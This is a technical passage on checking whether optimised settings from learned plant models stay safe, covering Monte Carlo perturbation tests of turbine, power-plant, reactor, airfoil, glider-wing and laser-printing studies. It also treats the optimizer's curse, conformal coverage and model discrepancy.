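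The spread is a poor warning because it depends on the model's slope, while the accuracy of a recommendation depends on the model's level. Write the network's prediction as f(x) = g(x) + e(x), where g is the turbine's true response and e is the network's error. The change in the prediction under a perturbation d is

f(x* + d) − f(x*) = [g(x* + d) − g(x*)] + [e(x* + d) − e(x*)].

If the network is wrong by 700 kJ/kWh at the optimum and by nearly the same amount close by, the second bracket is almost zero and the error cancels. For small, independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σⱼ on input j, the width of the 95% response interval is approximately

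3.92 √(Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)² σⱼ²).

This formula contains the network's slopes and the size of the noise, but not the difference between the network and the turbine.

An invented example shows that a model's response interval can stay narrow where its predictions are badly wrong. Suppose a turbine's true efficiency is 40 + 2x − x² percent, where x is a scaled input, so efficiency peaks at x = 1. The records cover only values of x between −1 and 0, where the straight line 40.17 + 3x fits the truth to within 0.17 points. With noise of 0.01 in x, the line gives a response interval 0.12 points wide at every operating point. Its prediction is off by less than 0.1 points at x = −0.5, but by about 12 points at x = 3, where it predicts 49.2% and the true value is 37%.

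Small neural networks behave similarly far from their data. The networks of Ansar and colleagues have one hidden layer, in which each unit applies the function u/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) to a weighted sum u of the inputs. This function is close to zero when u is very negative and close to u when u is large and positive. Far from the training data, most units are in one of these two ranges, so the network is almost linear. Its slope, and therefore its spread, stops changing, while its error can continue to grow. If the hidden units level off in both directions, as the hyperbolic tangent does, the network eventually becomes flat and the spread shrinks towards zero.

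One remedy is to use a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for every operating condition. The standard deviation usually grows with distance from the data. The test perturbs a proposed recipe to represent pipetting errors, variable raw materials and other disturbances, then scores the perturbed recipes by a lower confidence bound, 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. A recipe far from all previous experiments therefore scores poorly even if the mean prediction around it is steady. This works only if the standard deviations are realistic. *Data-driven Bi-level Optimization of Thermal Power Systems with embedded Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) instead replaces random noise with the worst nearby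 change for the 395 MW turbine, but still relies on a network to predict the result.

### Checking the energy balance

Simple physics can expose a bad optimum, such as the unconstrained 390 MW solution from the networks trained on the full range of records. This case is separate from the extrapolation trial, and the paper gives no Monte Carlo spread for it. The solution's heat rate is already known to conflict with its predicted efficiency, and its fuel flow conflicts with both. Ashraf and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves:

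| Published value | Calculation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted efficiency | none | 47.80% |
| Predicted heat rate, 6,793 kJ/kWh | 3,600 / 6,793 | 53.0% |
| Fuel flow, 28.56 pounds per second | 43.02% × 47.4 / 28.56 | about 71% |

The last row's efficiency comes from scaling the constrained solution at the same power. Using 28.56 pounds of the same gas per second instead of 47.4 would require a proportionally higher efficiency. The turbine can have only one efficiency at a time, so at least two of the three values must be wrong. All three exceed the highest efficiency in the plant's records.

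Heat rate and efficiency agree much more closely in the constrained solutions. At 390 MW, the heat rate of 8,447 kJ/kWh implies an efficiency of 42.6%, compared with a predicted 43.02%. At 305 MW, the two values are 40.8% and 40.98%. These gaps are no larger than the efficiency network's typical test error.

The same arithmetic shows a smaller inconsistency in the 2024 test. At 220 to 225 MW, Ashraf and colleagues reported a robust optimal efficiency of 36.85 ± 0.21%, which corresponds to a heat rate of 9,714 to 9,825 kJ/kWh. But the heat rate they reported was 9,997 ± 94 kJ/kWh, or 9,903 to 10,091. The two intervals do not overlap, so at least one must miss the true value.

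Ansar and colleagues note that satisfying the Mahalanobis constraint also "does not establish local prediction accuracy". Their optimiser maximised efficiency at five levels of fuel flow, and all five solutions satisfied the constraint. They then trained a second network to predict the heat-rate network's error and used it to correct the heat rate at these solutions. At four of the five, the predicted correction exceeded their warning threshold of 161 kJ/kWh.

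The energy balance provides a rough check on these corrections. The first heat-rate column below follows from the published corrections, and the last column is 3,600 divided by the predicted efficiency. Ansar and colleagues did not make this comparison.

| Fuel flow (pounds per second) | Original heat rate (kJ/kWh) | Corrected heat rate | Heat rate implied by efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32.8 | 9,671 | 9,208 | 9,293 |
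| 37.1 | 9,152 | 8,727 | 8,717 |
| 41.3 | 8,662 | 8,432 | 8,384 |
| 45.6 | 8,587 | 8,481 | 8,362 |
| 49.8 | 8,363 | 8,526 | 8,483 |

In every row, the correction brings the heat rate closer to the value implied by efficiency. This suggests that the original heat-rate predictions were poor at several of the optima, although the confirmation is not fully independent because the networks share the same training records. The corrections range from 106 to 462 kJ/kWh, far larger than the spreads of 33 to 40 kJ/kWh in the earlier input tests.

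The warning flag was only moderately accurate on the turbine's test records, where it caught 12 of the 22 large errors and raised 8 false alarms. It did better in a simulated oil refinery, catching 10 of 11. In one refinery series, all eight solutions satisfied the Mahalanobis constraint but still received a warning. However, the largest predicted correction in that series was only 0.1 kg/s in a flow of about 44 kg/s, so the warning meant that the error was large for a very accurate network. Ansar and colleagues recommend checking such solutions with new simulator runs or controlled plant trials.

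The energy balance can also miss errors that are consistent with each other. If the efficiency network predicted too high an efficiency and the heat-rate network predicted a correspondingly low heat rate, the two predictions would still agree. The fuel-flow calculation helps in that case because it compares the prediction with an input, provided that the power prediction and the fuel's energy content are right.

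### A threshold on the average response

*Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* (Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues, 2025) tested recommendations for an entire 1,180 MW power plant, in which exhaust heat from two gas turbines supplies a steam turbine. One of the gas turbines is probably the 395 MW machine, because their summary statistics are nearly the same. Even with the steam turbine included, the plant's recorded efficiency never exceeded 59.5%, well below the 71% implied by the bad fuel flow.

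The data consisted of 577 records, each averaged over 15 minutes. The team trained networks for each turbine and for the whole plant, using the turbines' outputs as inputs to the plant-level networks. They then optimised efficiency and heat rate at 950 and 1,090 MW, again with a Mahalanobis constraint.

The team tested robustness by simulating 10,000 conditions perturbed with Gaussian noise of 1% to 5% of each variable's operating range. This test is tougher than the one on the single turbine. For fuel flow, even 1% of the range is about 0.2 pounds per second, nearly four times the noise in the 305 MW test.

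The team counted a solution as robust if its "variance" was below 0.01. The appendix defines this quantity as

V(x*) = |F(x*) − f(x*)| / |f(x*)|,

where f(x*) is the undisturbed prediction and F(x*) is the average of the 10,000 perturbed predictions. V is therefore the relative shift in the average, which is different from a variance in the usual sense. The 2024 turbine test used the same formula. Dua and Ashraf (2024), in *What Does the Industry Want from Machine Learning?*, an abstract about the same two-stage method, describe the criterion in words as the variance of the responses, so a reader could easily mistake it for a limit on spread.

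The paper does not specify whether the formula uses physical units or outputs scaled between 0 and 1. In physical units, a threshold of 0.01 allows the average power to shift by 9.5 MW at 950 MW and by 10.9 MW at 1,090 MW. At the average values in the plant's records, it allows shifts of 0.57 percentage points in efficiency and 64 kJ/kWh in heat rate. These limits are larger than the plant-level networks' typical test errors of 7.9 MW, 0.29 points and 54 kJ/kWh. The efficiency limit is three-quarters of the 0.76-point average gain reported in the study. With scaled outputs, the limit at 950 MW would be only 2.7 MW.

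The larger problem is that increases and decreases cancel in the average. Suppose the plant's power is the sum of the three turbines' outputs, and each output varies independently with a standard deviation of 5% of its range. The standard deviations are 10.5, 8.7 and 4.2 MW, which combine to 14.3 MW for the plant. About 5% of runs would miss the target by more than 28 MW. But the average would equal the target, so V would be zero and the solution would pass with a perfect score.

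V detects the drop in average performance at a sharp peak. An engineer interested in fuel consumption over a month might care more about that average than about individual runs, but to check a safety limit, the engineer needs to know how often individual runs cross it.

The 950 MW solution passed with 1% noise, with plant-level V values of 0.0002 for power, 0.0002 for efficiency and 0.0001 for heat rate. The 1,090 MW solution passed with 5% noise, with values of 0.0009 for power, 0.0062 for efficiency and 0.0004 for heat rate. The last two values are hard to reconcile if they are in physical units. Heat rate is inversely proportional to efficiency, so a 0.62% shift in average efficiency should shift heat rate by a similar percentage, but the reported shift is only 0.04%. Either the team used scaled outputs or the two networks became inconsistent under the larger noise.

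### Counting perturbations that stay feasible

Iannello, Charitopoulos and Materazzi (2026), in *Accelerating Design of Chemical Recycling of Plastic Waste through Digitalization*, used a measure closer to a failure probability. They studied a pyrolysis reactor, which breaks down plastic waste by heating it without oxygen. They sought the temperature (between 650 and 850 °C) and plastic feed rate (between 20 and 30 kg/h) that would minimise the flow of tar, an unwanted by-product.

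Iannello and colleagues trained a neural network on 100 results from a simple reactor model. The training penalised predictions in which the mass leaving the reactor differed from the mass entering it. They then added up to 200 points, one at a time, each from the region where the network violated the mass balance most. After each addition, they retrained the network, found a new optimum and perturbed that optimum with Gaussian noise.

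A perturbed condition counted as feasible if it met two requirements. The predicted ratio of hydrogen to methane in the gas had to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and the mass-balance error had to be no more than 0.01. The team calculated three measures:

- The feasibility retention ratio is the number of feasible perturbed conditions divided by the total number.
- The relative uncertainty is the 95% interval for the tar flow divided by the tar flow at the optimum.
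- The robustness index is (1 − relative uncertainty) × feasibility retention ratio.

One minus the feasibility retention ratio is an estimate of the failure probability according to the network. The robustness index reached its highest value after 191 added points, and then fell sharply:

| | After 191 added points | After 200 added points |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness index | 0.538 | 0.157 |
| Temperature | 777 °C | 705 °C |
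| Plastic feed | 22.9 kg/h | 20.1 kg/h |
| Tar flow | 7.37 kg/h | 6.17 kg/h |
| Tar as a share of feed | 32% | 31% |

Iannello and colleagues prefer the first optimum, which is farther from the edge of the feasible region. Its tar flow is 19% higher, but most of that difference comes from processing more plastic.

The index combines the retention ratio and its relative uncertainty, which are better kept separate for safety purposes. A retention ratio of 0.9 with a relative uncertainty of 0.4 gives an index of 0.54, and so does a ratio of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.1, but the failure probability is 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. An index of 0.538 means only that the retention ratio is at least 0.538, so up to 46% of perturbations could be infeasible at the preferred optimum.

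It is also unclear how many of these failures would happen in a real reactor. The mass-balance requirement, which resembles the energy-balance check for the turbine, is a sensible way to reject unreliable predictions. A real reactor conserves mass at every setting, though, so a mass-balance failure is a fault in the network. The second optimum is only 0.1 kg/h above the lower end of the permitted feed range, 20 kg/h, which the team chose simply as a reasonable lower value for a medium-sized reactor. If conditions below 20 kg/h count as infeasible, as the definition implies, nearly half of the perturbations could fail for that reason alone.

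The gas requirement is a more plausible operating limit. In the reactor model, the hydrogen-to-methane ratio changes linearly with temperature. A line through the two optima crosses 0.4 at about 680 °C and 0.6 at about 814 °C, so the model's feasible region should be a simple temperature band. The network's region after 200 points was fragmented, probably because of its mass-balance errors. Iannello and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the original model takes little computation to run. Running the perturbed conditions through that model would have shown which failures came from the network.

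## Errors in the learned model and uncertainty in its parameters

Perturbing only the inputs leaves the learned model's errors unchanged, so a test must also vary the model to show their effect. Engineers can vary the model in several ways, which represent different sources of error.

### Ways to vary the model

A Bayesian model assigns probabilities to many possible functions, with higher probabilities for those that fit the plant's records. Each draw from this posterior distribution is a complete alternative plant model. In a Bayesian neural network, a draw is a full set of weights. A Gaussian process gives the predictions at any N operating conditions a joint Gaussian distribution, with a covariance for every pair. The test can therefore draw the responses at all N perturbed conditions together, using the same matrix factorisation that produces correlated inputs. Drawing each response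 separately would give neighbouring conditions unrelated errors, which would make the model look noisy, when the main danger is that it is consistently too high or too low around the optimum.

These draws represent parameter uncertainty only under the model's own assumptions. A Gaussian process that assumes slow changes gives narrow intervals far from the data, even if the plant changes quickly. Gaussian processes also scale poorly to large datasets. For that reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead. The network condenses the shape of an airfoil (the cross-section of a wing) and the flow around it into 18 random numbers rather than fixed ones. Sampling those numbers 16 times gives 16 drag predictions, whose spread indicates the uncertainty.

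An ensemble is a set of models fitted separately, usually with different starting weights and different selections of the records. For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained ensembles of three and six networks, each on a random 90% of the training data. The spread between members shows how much a prediction depends on which records were selected and on randomness in training. It misses any error that the members share, such as one caused by compressor dirt when none of the records include its effect. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, found only a weak correlation (0.07 to 0.30) between the disagreement among five networks and their actual error. They added a minimum uncertainty to each output so that close agreement would not count as near-certainty.

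An approach that needs less computation adds random changes to the numbers inside a single model. This makes sense for a physical constant with a known uncertainty, such as a heat-transfer coefficient that a laboratory has measured to within 10%. It makes much less sense for fitted weights, because an error in one tends to offset an error in another. Suppose a straight line predicts metal temperature from fuel flow, the records centre on 45 pounds per second, and the slope has a standard deviation of 0.2 °C per pound per second. If the slope is too steep, the intercept must be too low, or the line would miss the records. The prediction at 45 may then have a standard deviation of only 0.5 °C, even though the intercept has one of 9 °C. Drawing the slope and intercept independently would raise the prediction's standard deviation to 12.7 °C, and most of the resulting lines would fit the data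 poorly. An engineer can avoid this by drawing the weights together, using their joint covariance, which approximates the Bayesian method.

The last approach keeps the model unchanged and adds random errors to its output. The engineer draws these errors from the differences between predictions and measurements on held-out records, which the training did not use. These differences reflect every source of error in those records, including model-form error. But they also include sensor noise and some of the input variation that the test adds separately, so the test can count the same uncertainty twice. Errors from the middle of the recorded operating range may also be much too small for an optimum at its edge.

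### The two-loop test

Once the model varies, the engineer has to decide how long each version of it stays in use. The two-loop test keeps it fixed for a whole batch of runs:

1. In the outer loop, draw one version of the model, θⱼ. This could be a set of weights, a member of an ensemble or an offset to the output.
2. In the inner loop, keep θⱼ fixed, draw N input changes as before, and record the share pⱼ that break a limit.
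3. Return to step 1, and repeat until there are M versions.

The result is a list of failure probabilities, p₁ to p_M, each calculated on the assumption that one version of the model is right. The engineer doesn't know which version is right, so the test gives a distribution of failure probabilities.

In the 500 °C example, input variation gives the metal temperature a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the limit is 510 °C. Suppose the model's prediction also has an unknown constant error e with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 °C, independent of the input variation. If the true temperature is e degrees above the prediction, the failure probability is

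p(e) = 1 − Φ((10 − e)/4),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The table ranks the possible versions of the model from the most favourable to the least.

| Position among model versions | True centre | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 490.1 °C | 0.00003% |
| 25th percentile | 496.0 °C | 0.02% |
| Median | 500.0 °C | 0.62% |
| 75th percentile | 504.0 °C | 6.8% |
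| 90th percentile | 507.7 °C | 28% |
| 95th percentile | 509.9 °C | 49% |

The median is 0.62%, the same as in the input test, but the average is about 8.3% because the bad versions raise it far more than the good ones lower it. A direct calculation gives the same average. The two independent variations combine to a standard deviation of √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 °C, which puts the limit only 1.39 standard deviations above the prediction.

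A merged test would draw a new model and new inputs for every run, count the failures and report only the 8.3%. That figure is correct as an average, but it poorly describes how the turbine will behave. Suppose conditions change independently every hour. If the whole 7.2 °C were hourly fluctuation, the turbine would have a 42% chance of getting through ten hours without exceeding the limit. With a constant model error, the chance is about 73%, because most versions of the model imply very few failures. But there is also a 5% chance that the turbine exceeds the limit more than half the time, which the merged result doesn't show.

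The merged test also doesn't show which remedy would work. A steadier fuel valve would reduce the 4 °C but not the 6 °C. A few accurate measurements of the metal temperature near 500 °C would reduce only the 6 °C, and could show that the turbine's true failure probability is close to zero or close to a half. The same ambiguity arises in a 59-run reactor analysis if the analyst varies uncertain physical constants and plant conditions together, because the 95/95 claim then covers a mixture of the two.

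Yang and colleagues justify treating the two alike. Their surrogate's error is epistemic (it comes from lack of knowledge), but they argue that it behaves like aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation, once the trained surrogate is fixed and the optimiser can't improve it. Treating them alike is reasonable for choosing between designs, where engineers often want an average over everything unknown. It is less convincing for forecasting operation, because the model's error at a given setting does not fluctuate from hour to hour.

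Merging does give a more precise average for the same amount of computing. With M versions and N runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is

Var(p)/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN),

where E denotes an average over the versions. In the example, 200 versions with 1,000 runs each would estimate the 8.3% with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, while 200,000 merged runs would reduce it to about 0.06 points. An engineer who needs the distribution should therefore spend a large part of the budget on the outer loop. An ensemble of five networks allows only five outer draws, however many inner runs follow.

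### The optimiser's curse

The 8.3% figure is based on the assumption that the model's error is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. That may be true of a setting an engineer picked in advance, but an optimiser picks a setting because its prediction looks good, so the actual result tends to be worse than predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in business decisions, and its argument applies equally to operating conditions.

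Suppose n options have true values μᵢ, and the model predicts Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where each error εᵢ averages zero. The optimiser chooses the option with the highest Vᵢ. It is more likely to choose an option with a positive error than one with a negative error, so the chosen option's error is positive on average even though each prediction is unbiased.

The effect is clearest when all the options are equally good, because the errors alone then determine which one is selected. The table uses independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.40 points, similar to the efficiency network's test error in the 395 MW study.

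| Equally good options | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Average overestimate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.5 |

The apparent best of 100 equally good settings would fall about 1.0 point short of its prediction. For the network covering the 1,180 MW plant, whose test error was 0.29 points, the same calculation gives a shortfall of 0.73 points, nearly as much as the 0.76-point average gain that Ashraf and colleagues reported. A predicted gain of this size therefore needs to be confirmed in the plant, though it may still be real, because the calculation assumes the worst case of equally good options and unrelated errors.

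The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the best option is chosen 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, more than twice the 0.22 in the original paper. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the best option is chosen 98% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

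Correlation between errors also reduces the overestimate. A smooth network that predicts too high at one setting will probably do the same at a slightly different one. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so with ρ = 0.9 the 1.0 point becomes 0.32. An optimiser that tries 10,000 settings in a small neighbourhood will therefore overestimate less than it would if the errors were independent. But a search over nine inputs also compares settings that are far apart, where the correlation may be close to zero. Any error that all the settings share doesn't affect which one the optimiser chooses, but it can still take the turbine over a limit.

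Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each prediction towards what the engineer would have expected beforehand. If true efficiencies vary around an average m with variance τ², and prediction errors have variance σ², the corrected value is

m + (V − m) τ²/(τ² + σ²).

When τ and σ are both 0.40 points, an option that appears 1.0 point better than average is expected to be only 0.5 points better. This correction leaves the ranking unchanged if every prediction has the same σ. If σ is larger far from the data, remote settings lose more of their apparent advantage, and the optimiser may well choose a different setting. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, notes that a paper on multilevel decision trees applied a similar hierarchical Bayesian analysis a year after Smith and Winkler.

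When running hotter improves efficiency, the same selection favours settings where the model underestimates metal temperature. If the model underestimated the temperature at the chosen setting by 3 °C on average, with the same 6 °C spread around that average, the average failure probability in the example would rise from 8.3% to about 17%.

### Held-out error and error at the optimum

Average held-out error understates the error at an optimum for two reasons. The optimiser selects for conditions where the model's errors are favourable, but the average counts favourable and unfavourable errors equally. The optimum also often lies where records are sparse, so an average dominated by well-recorded conditions is a poor guide to the error there.

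Yang and colleagues measured the difference in airfoil design. They ran 17,386 flow simulations on 1,420 airfoils and trained a network to predict drag. On test airfoils, the network's average error in mean drag was about 1 count, a unit equal to 0.0001 in the drag coefficient. An evolutionary algorithm then used the network to reduce the mean drag of three starting airfoils over six flight speeds, with five repeats for each. Flow simulations of the winning designs gave the true results:

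| Starting airfoil | Predicted reduction (counts) | True reduction | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, the thinnest | 22.6 | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| A2 | 19.8 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| A3, the standard RAE2822 | 92.9 | 65.4 | 27.5 |

The errors at the optima were about 5 to 29 times the average test error, and in all three cases the average prediction was too optimistic. These sizes are uncertain because there were only five repeats; the 27.5 figure has a standard error of 14.6. Distance from the training data does not fully explain the errors, since A1 lay outside the range of training shapes but A3 had the larger error. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to their network starting from one real simulation of each candidate at cruising speed.

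They then repeated the search, minimising the upper end of a 90% interval for the drag instead of the predicted drag itself. A design with an uncertain prediction therefore needed a much lower predicted drag than a well-understood one to be chosen. The average errors fell to 8.1, 3.3 and 7.2 counts. The true reductions rose to 26.9, 22.7 and 87.5, because the unpenalised search had spent effort on designs that had low drag only in the network's predictions. The remaining errors were still three to eight times the test error, so the intervals had not removed the curse.

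### Coverage at optimised points

A penalty or a two-loop test is reliable only if the model's intervals are wide enough. The usual check is coverage, the share of real outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals. Yang and colleagues stretched their intervals until they contained 90% of the training results. On test airfoils, their network had 89.5% coverage, and the ensembles of three and six networks had 89.2% and 87.6%. Coverage alone understates the problem with the six-network ensemble, because 9.2% of true values lay above the interval, where drag is worse than expected, instead of the intended 5%.

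Good coverage on test data doesn't guarantee good coverage at an optimum. In the earlier example of 100 equally good options, suppose every prediction has a perfectly calibrated 95% interval, 1.96 standard deviations either side. The interval for the apparent best option contains the truth only if none of the 100 errors exceeds +1.96 standard deviations. The chance of that is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%.

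Conformal prediction, a popular way of calibrating intervals, has the same limitation. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) describes conformal prediction as a framework that can add a statistical guarantee to any method of producing intervals. The engineer sets aside a calibration set and gives each record a score, such as the size of the error divided by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. For 95% intervals and n calibration records, the engineer sorts the scores, takes the one in position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up, and multiplies every future uncertainty estimate by it. The guarantee does not require Gaussian errors or a good model. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025) states it for repeated samples from a single distribution, so it holds on average over conditions like those in the calibration set. An optimiser does not sample its recommendations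 from that distribution, so the guarantee does not cover them. *Localized conformal model selection* (2026) describes a related problem in which naive conformal intervals, computed after choosing between models, often cover too few outcomes.

Fath Lipaei and colleagues tested coverage on optimised designs. They trained five networks on simulations from a database of 150,000 glider-wing cases produced with Tornado, a fast aerodynamic solver, and calibrated the intervals on 15,000 separate cases. They then screened 16,384 wing shapes at three speeds and found 2,998 that met every requirement. They fixed a selection of 20 before running Tornado on them, which produced 60 new simulations. A simulation counted as covered only if all 14 outputs fell inside their intervals.

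| 95% interval | Ordinary test cases | Deliberately extreme cases | Optimised wings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble spread | 17.5% | 11.7% | 10 of 60 |
| Joint conformal | 94.7% | 73.8% | 58 of 60 |
| Conformal, wider far from the data | 95.0% | 91.1% | 58 of 60 |

The raw ensemble intervals were far too narrow, and their coverage was just as poor on ordinary test cases, so selection wasn't the cause. Joint coverage also makes the individual intervals look worse than they were, because it requires all 14 outputs to fall within their intervals at once. If the outputs were independent, 95% coverage for each would give only 49% joint coverage, and a joint coverage of 17.5% would correspond to about 88% for each. Calibrating the outputs one at a time raised joint coverage on test cases to only 58.3%. The joint method instead scores each calibration case by its worst output, which widened the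 intervals to 3.34 times the estimated uncertainty.

The intervals contained the true value in 58 of 60 runs, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The exact binomial interval for coverage is 88% to 99.6%, and even that is too narrow because each wing appears three times. The experiment was also a mild test of the optimiser's curse, because the search compared a fixed set of shapes instead of repeatedly moving towards better predictions. It also rejected any wing too far from the training data and chose most of the 20 finalists for variety. Only four finalists were chosen for being the best at something, and both misses came from their 12 runs. The two wings that missed had the lowest bending load and the best directional behaviour, and their true drag coefficients were above the interval by 1.6% and 0.2% respectively. At the speed where it missed, the wing with the lowest bending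 load needed an angle of attack of 7.31°, close to the 7.5° edge of the database. Two misses are too few to prove a pattern, but the optimiser's curse would make misses more likely among these four finalists.

The extreme cases better show what happens when an optimiser moves away from familiar designs. Joint conformal coverage fell to 73.8%, and restoring it to 91.1% required intervals that were 55% wider on average. Fath Lipaei and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for optimised wings, and they describe the 60 runs as an empirical check against Tornado. That solver omits skin friction, flow separation and shock waves, so an interval that always covers Tornado's result can still miss the drag of a real glider.

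### Model discrepancy

In 2001, Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to include the difference between a simulator and reality. In a simplified form, their model of a measurement z at condition x is

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where η is the simulator, θ its unknown parameters, δ the discrepancy and ε the measurement error. The discrepancy is what remains when the parameters take their best possible values, which makes it a mathematical form of model-form error. Kennedy and O'Hagan described δ with a Gaussian process and estimated it together with θ. They illustrated the method with measurements of a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

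Leaving δ out can produce a wrong parameter estimate with a small uncertainty. *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) uses the example of an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, so its output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). Fitting the simulator to 91 measurements with x between 0.1 and 4 gives β = 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, more than six standard deviations from the true value. With unlimited data, the estimate settles at 0.565 and its uncertainty falls to zero. A test that drew β from this distribution would sample around the wrong value, and more data would make the test look more precise without correcting the error.

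Adding δ widens the uncertainty in β and corrects predictions within the range of the data, but any value of β can then fit perfectly with some choice of δ. For example, the real machine produces 2.17 units of work at x = 4, which the model matches with β = 0.65 and δ = −0.43, or with β = 0.565 and δ = −0.09. Sparse data cannot separate these combinations, and O'Hagan shows that even unlimited data would not. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) conclude that only meaningful prior knowledge can resolve the confusion between β and δ. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) cites a proof by Tuo and Wu that the original method can give unreasonable parameter estimates.

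A Monte Carlo test that includes both terms has to sample them jointly. Pairing β = 0.65 with δ = −0.09 would predict 2.51 units at x = 4, which contradicts the data. In matching pairs, the two terms compensate for each other, so predictions within the range of the data are reliable even though neither term is known.

The compensation fails outside the data, where a recommended optimum may lie. A Gaussian process centred on zero returns to zero far from its data, so the simulator eventually goes uncorrected. At x = 6, the real machine produces 3.0 units. Without a correction, the fitted β = 0.565 predicts 3.4 units, while the true value of 0.65 predicts 3.9. The true value gives the worse prediction because the fitted value partly accounts for friction. Lawrence and colleagues warn of a similar limit for hybrid models in which a learned component supplies a quantity, such as a reaction rate,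 to physical equations. They don't expect the hybrid to outperform the physical model alone if the equations have the wrong structure.

An engineer's knowledge of the missing physics can help. For the machine, O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero at zero effort and to become more negative as effort increased, as friction losses would. In the same example, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true β only with realistic assumptions of this sort. For a turbine, the equivalent might be that dirt on the compressor blades can only reduce efficiency. Such knowledge is harder to get for conditions the plant has never run in, and more records from its usual range do not supply it. In O'Hagan's example, no number of measurements below x = 4 makes the prediction at x = 6 reliable.

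## How the assumed uncertainty changes the result

Before sampling begins, an engineer has to choose how large the perturbations will be and how they will be correlated. Testing the same recommendations under several perturbation models shows how much this choice matters. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani (2026) did this in *AgentAM* for an AI agent that recommends settings for printing metal parts.

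The printer spreads a thin layer of stainless steel powder, melts it along narrow tracks with a laser, and repeats this for each layer. An engineer describes the goal in ordinary language. The agent, which runs on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, passes the request to prediction and search tools and reports the laser power and scan speed they return.

### The printing test

The main objective was to minimise spatter, the metal droplets and powder that the laser throws out, which can cause defects where they land. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani fitted their learned model to 279 simulations of a single laser track, at powers from 160 to 430 W and speeds from 100 to 1,500 mm/s. The model predicts the spatter and the depth, width and length of the melt pool, which is the liquid metal under the laser. A setting fails if the pool's shape indicates one of these defects:

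- Keyhole: the depth is more than 1.25 times the width. Pools this deep and narrow can leave pores.
- Lack of fusion: the depth is less than 137 µm, the thickness of the powder layer, so the new layer does not bond to the metal below.
- Balling: the length is between 2.35 and 3.7 times the width. A long pool tends to break up.

All other settings count as "Good".

Spatter generally falls as the laser delivers less energy, until the pool becomes too shallow. The search for minimum spatter therefore tends to stop near the lack-of-fusion limit. In 12 of 17 requests, the plain optimum was within 10 µm of that limit. A second search, margin-aware optimisation, also minimises spatter but considers only settings that keep a minimum distance from every limit (15 µm for depth) and from the edges of the simulated range.

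Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani tested each recommended setting by changing its power and speed by random percentages 1,000 times. The share of these draws still classed as Good estimated the probability of avoiding all three defects. In the basic version, the errors in power and speed were independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 2%. Other versions changed the size of the errors, correlated them, or added errors to the predicted pool dimensions. The team obtained some of the errors in pool dimensions by refitting the model to four-fifths of the simulations at a time and recording its errors on the rest.

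The table gives the median probability of staying Good across the 17 requests.

| Perturbation model | Plain optimum | Margin-aware optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% noise | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 3% noise | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 2% noise, correlation +0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% noise, correlation −0.8 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 2% noise and 5% geometry errors | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| 2% noise and held-out geometry errors | 0.72 | 0.91 |
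| 2% noise and 10% geometry errors | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The median failure probability of the plain optima ranges from almost zero to 33%, even though every row uses the same settings and learned model. The margin-aware optima do at least as well in every row. The comparison between the two searches is therefore much more reliable than any single probability in the table.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani chose the 2% and 5% levels as representative values rather than measuring them. The held-out errors were larger, with a standard deviation of 9.5% for the pool's length and 8.5% for its other two dimensions.

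### Why the correlation matters

The pool's depth depends largely on the energy the laser delivers per millimetre of track, which is power divided by speed. This energy stays the same if power and speed both rise by 2%, but increases by about 4% if power rises by 2% and speed falls by 2%.

For small errors, the percentage error in power divided by speed is the error in power minus the error in speed. If both have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

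σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If power and scan speed each have 2% noise, the relative standard deviation of their ratio is 1.3% for a correlation of +0.8, 2.8% for independent errors and 3.8% for a correlation of −0.8. A positive correlation could arise in a printer that reduces its power whenever the scanner slows down. An engineer who assumes independence without checking could overestimate the variation in that printer, or underestimate it in one whose errors are negatively correlated.

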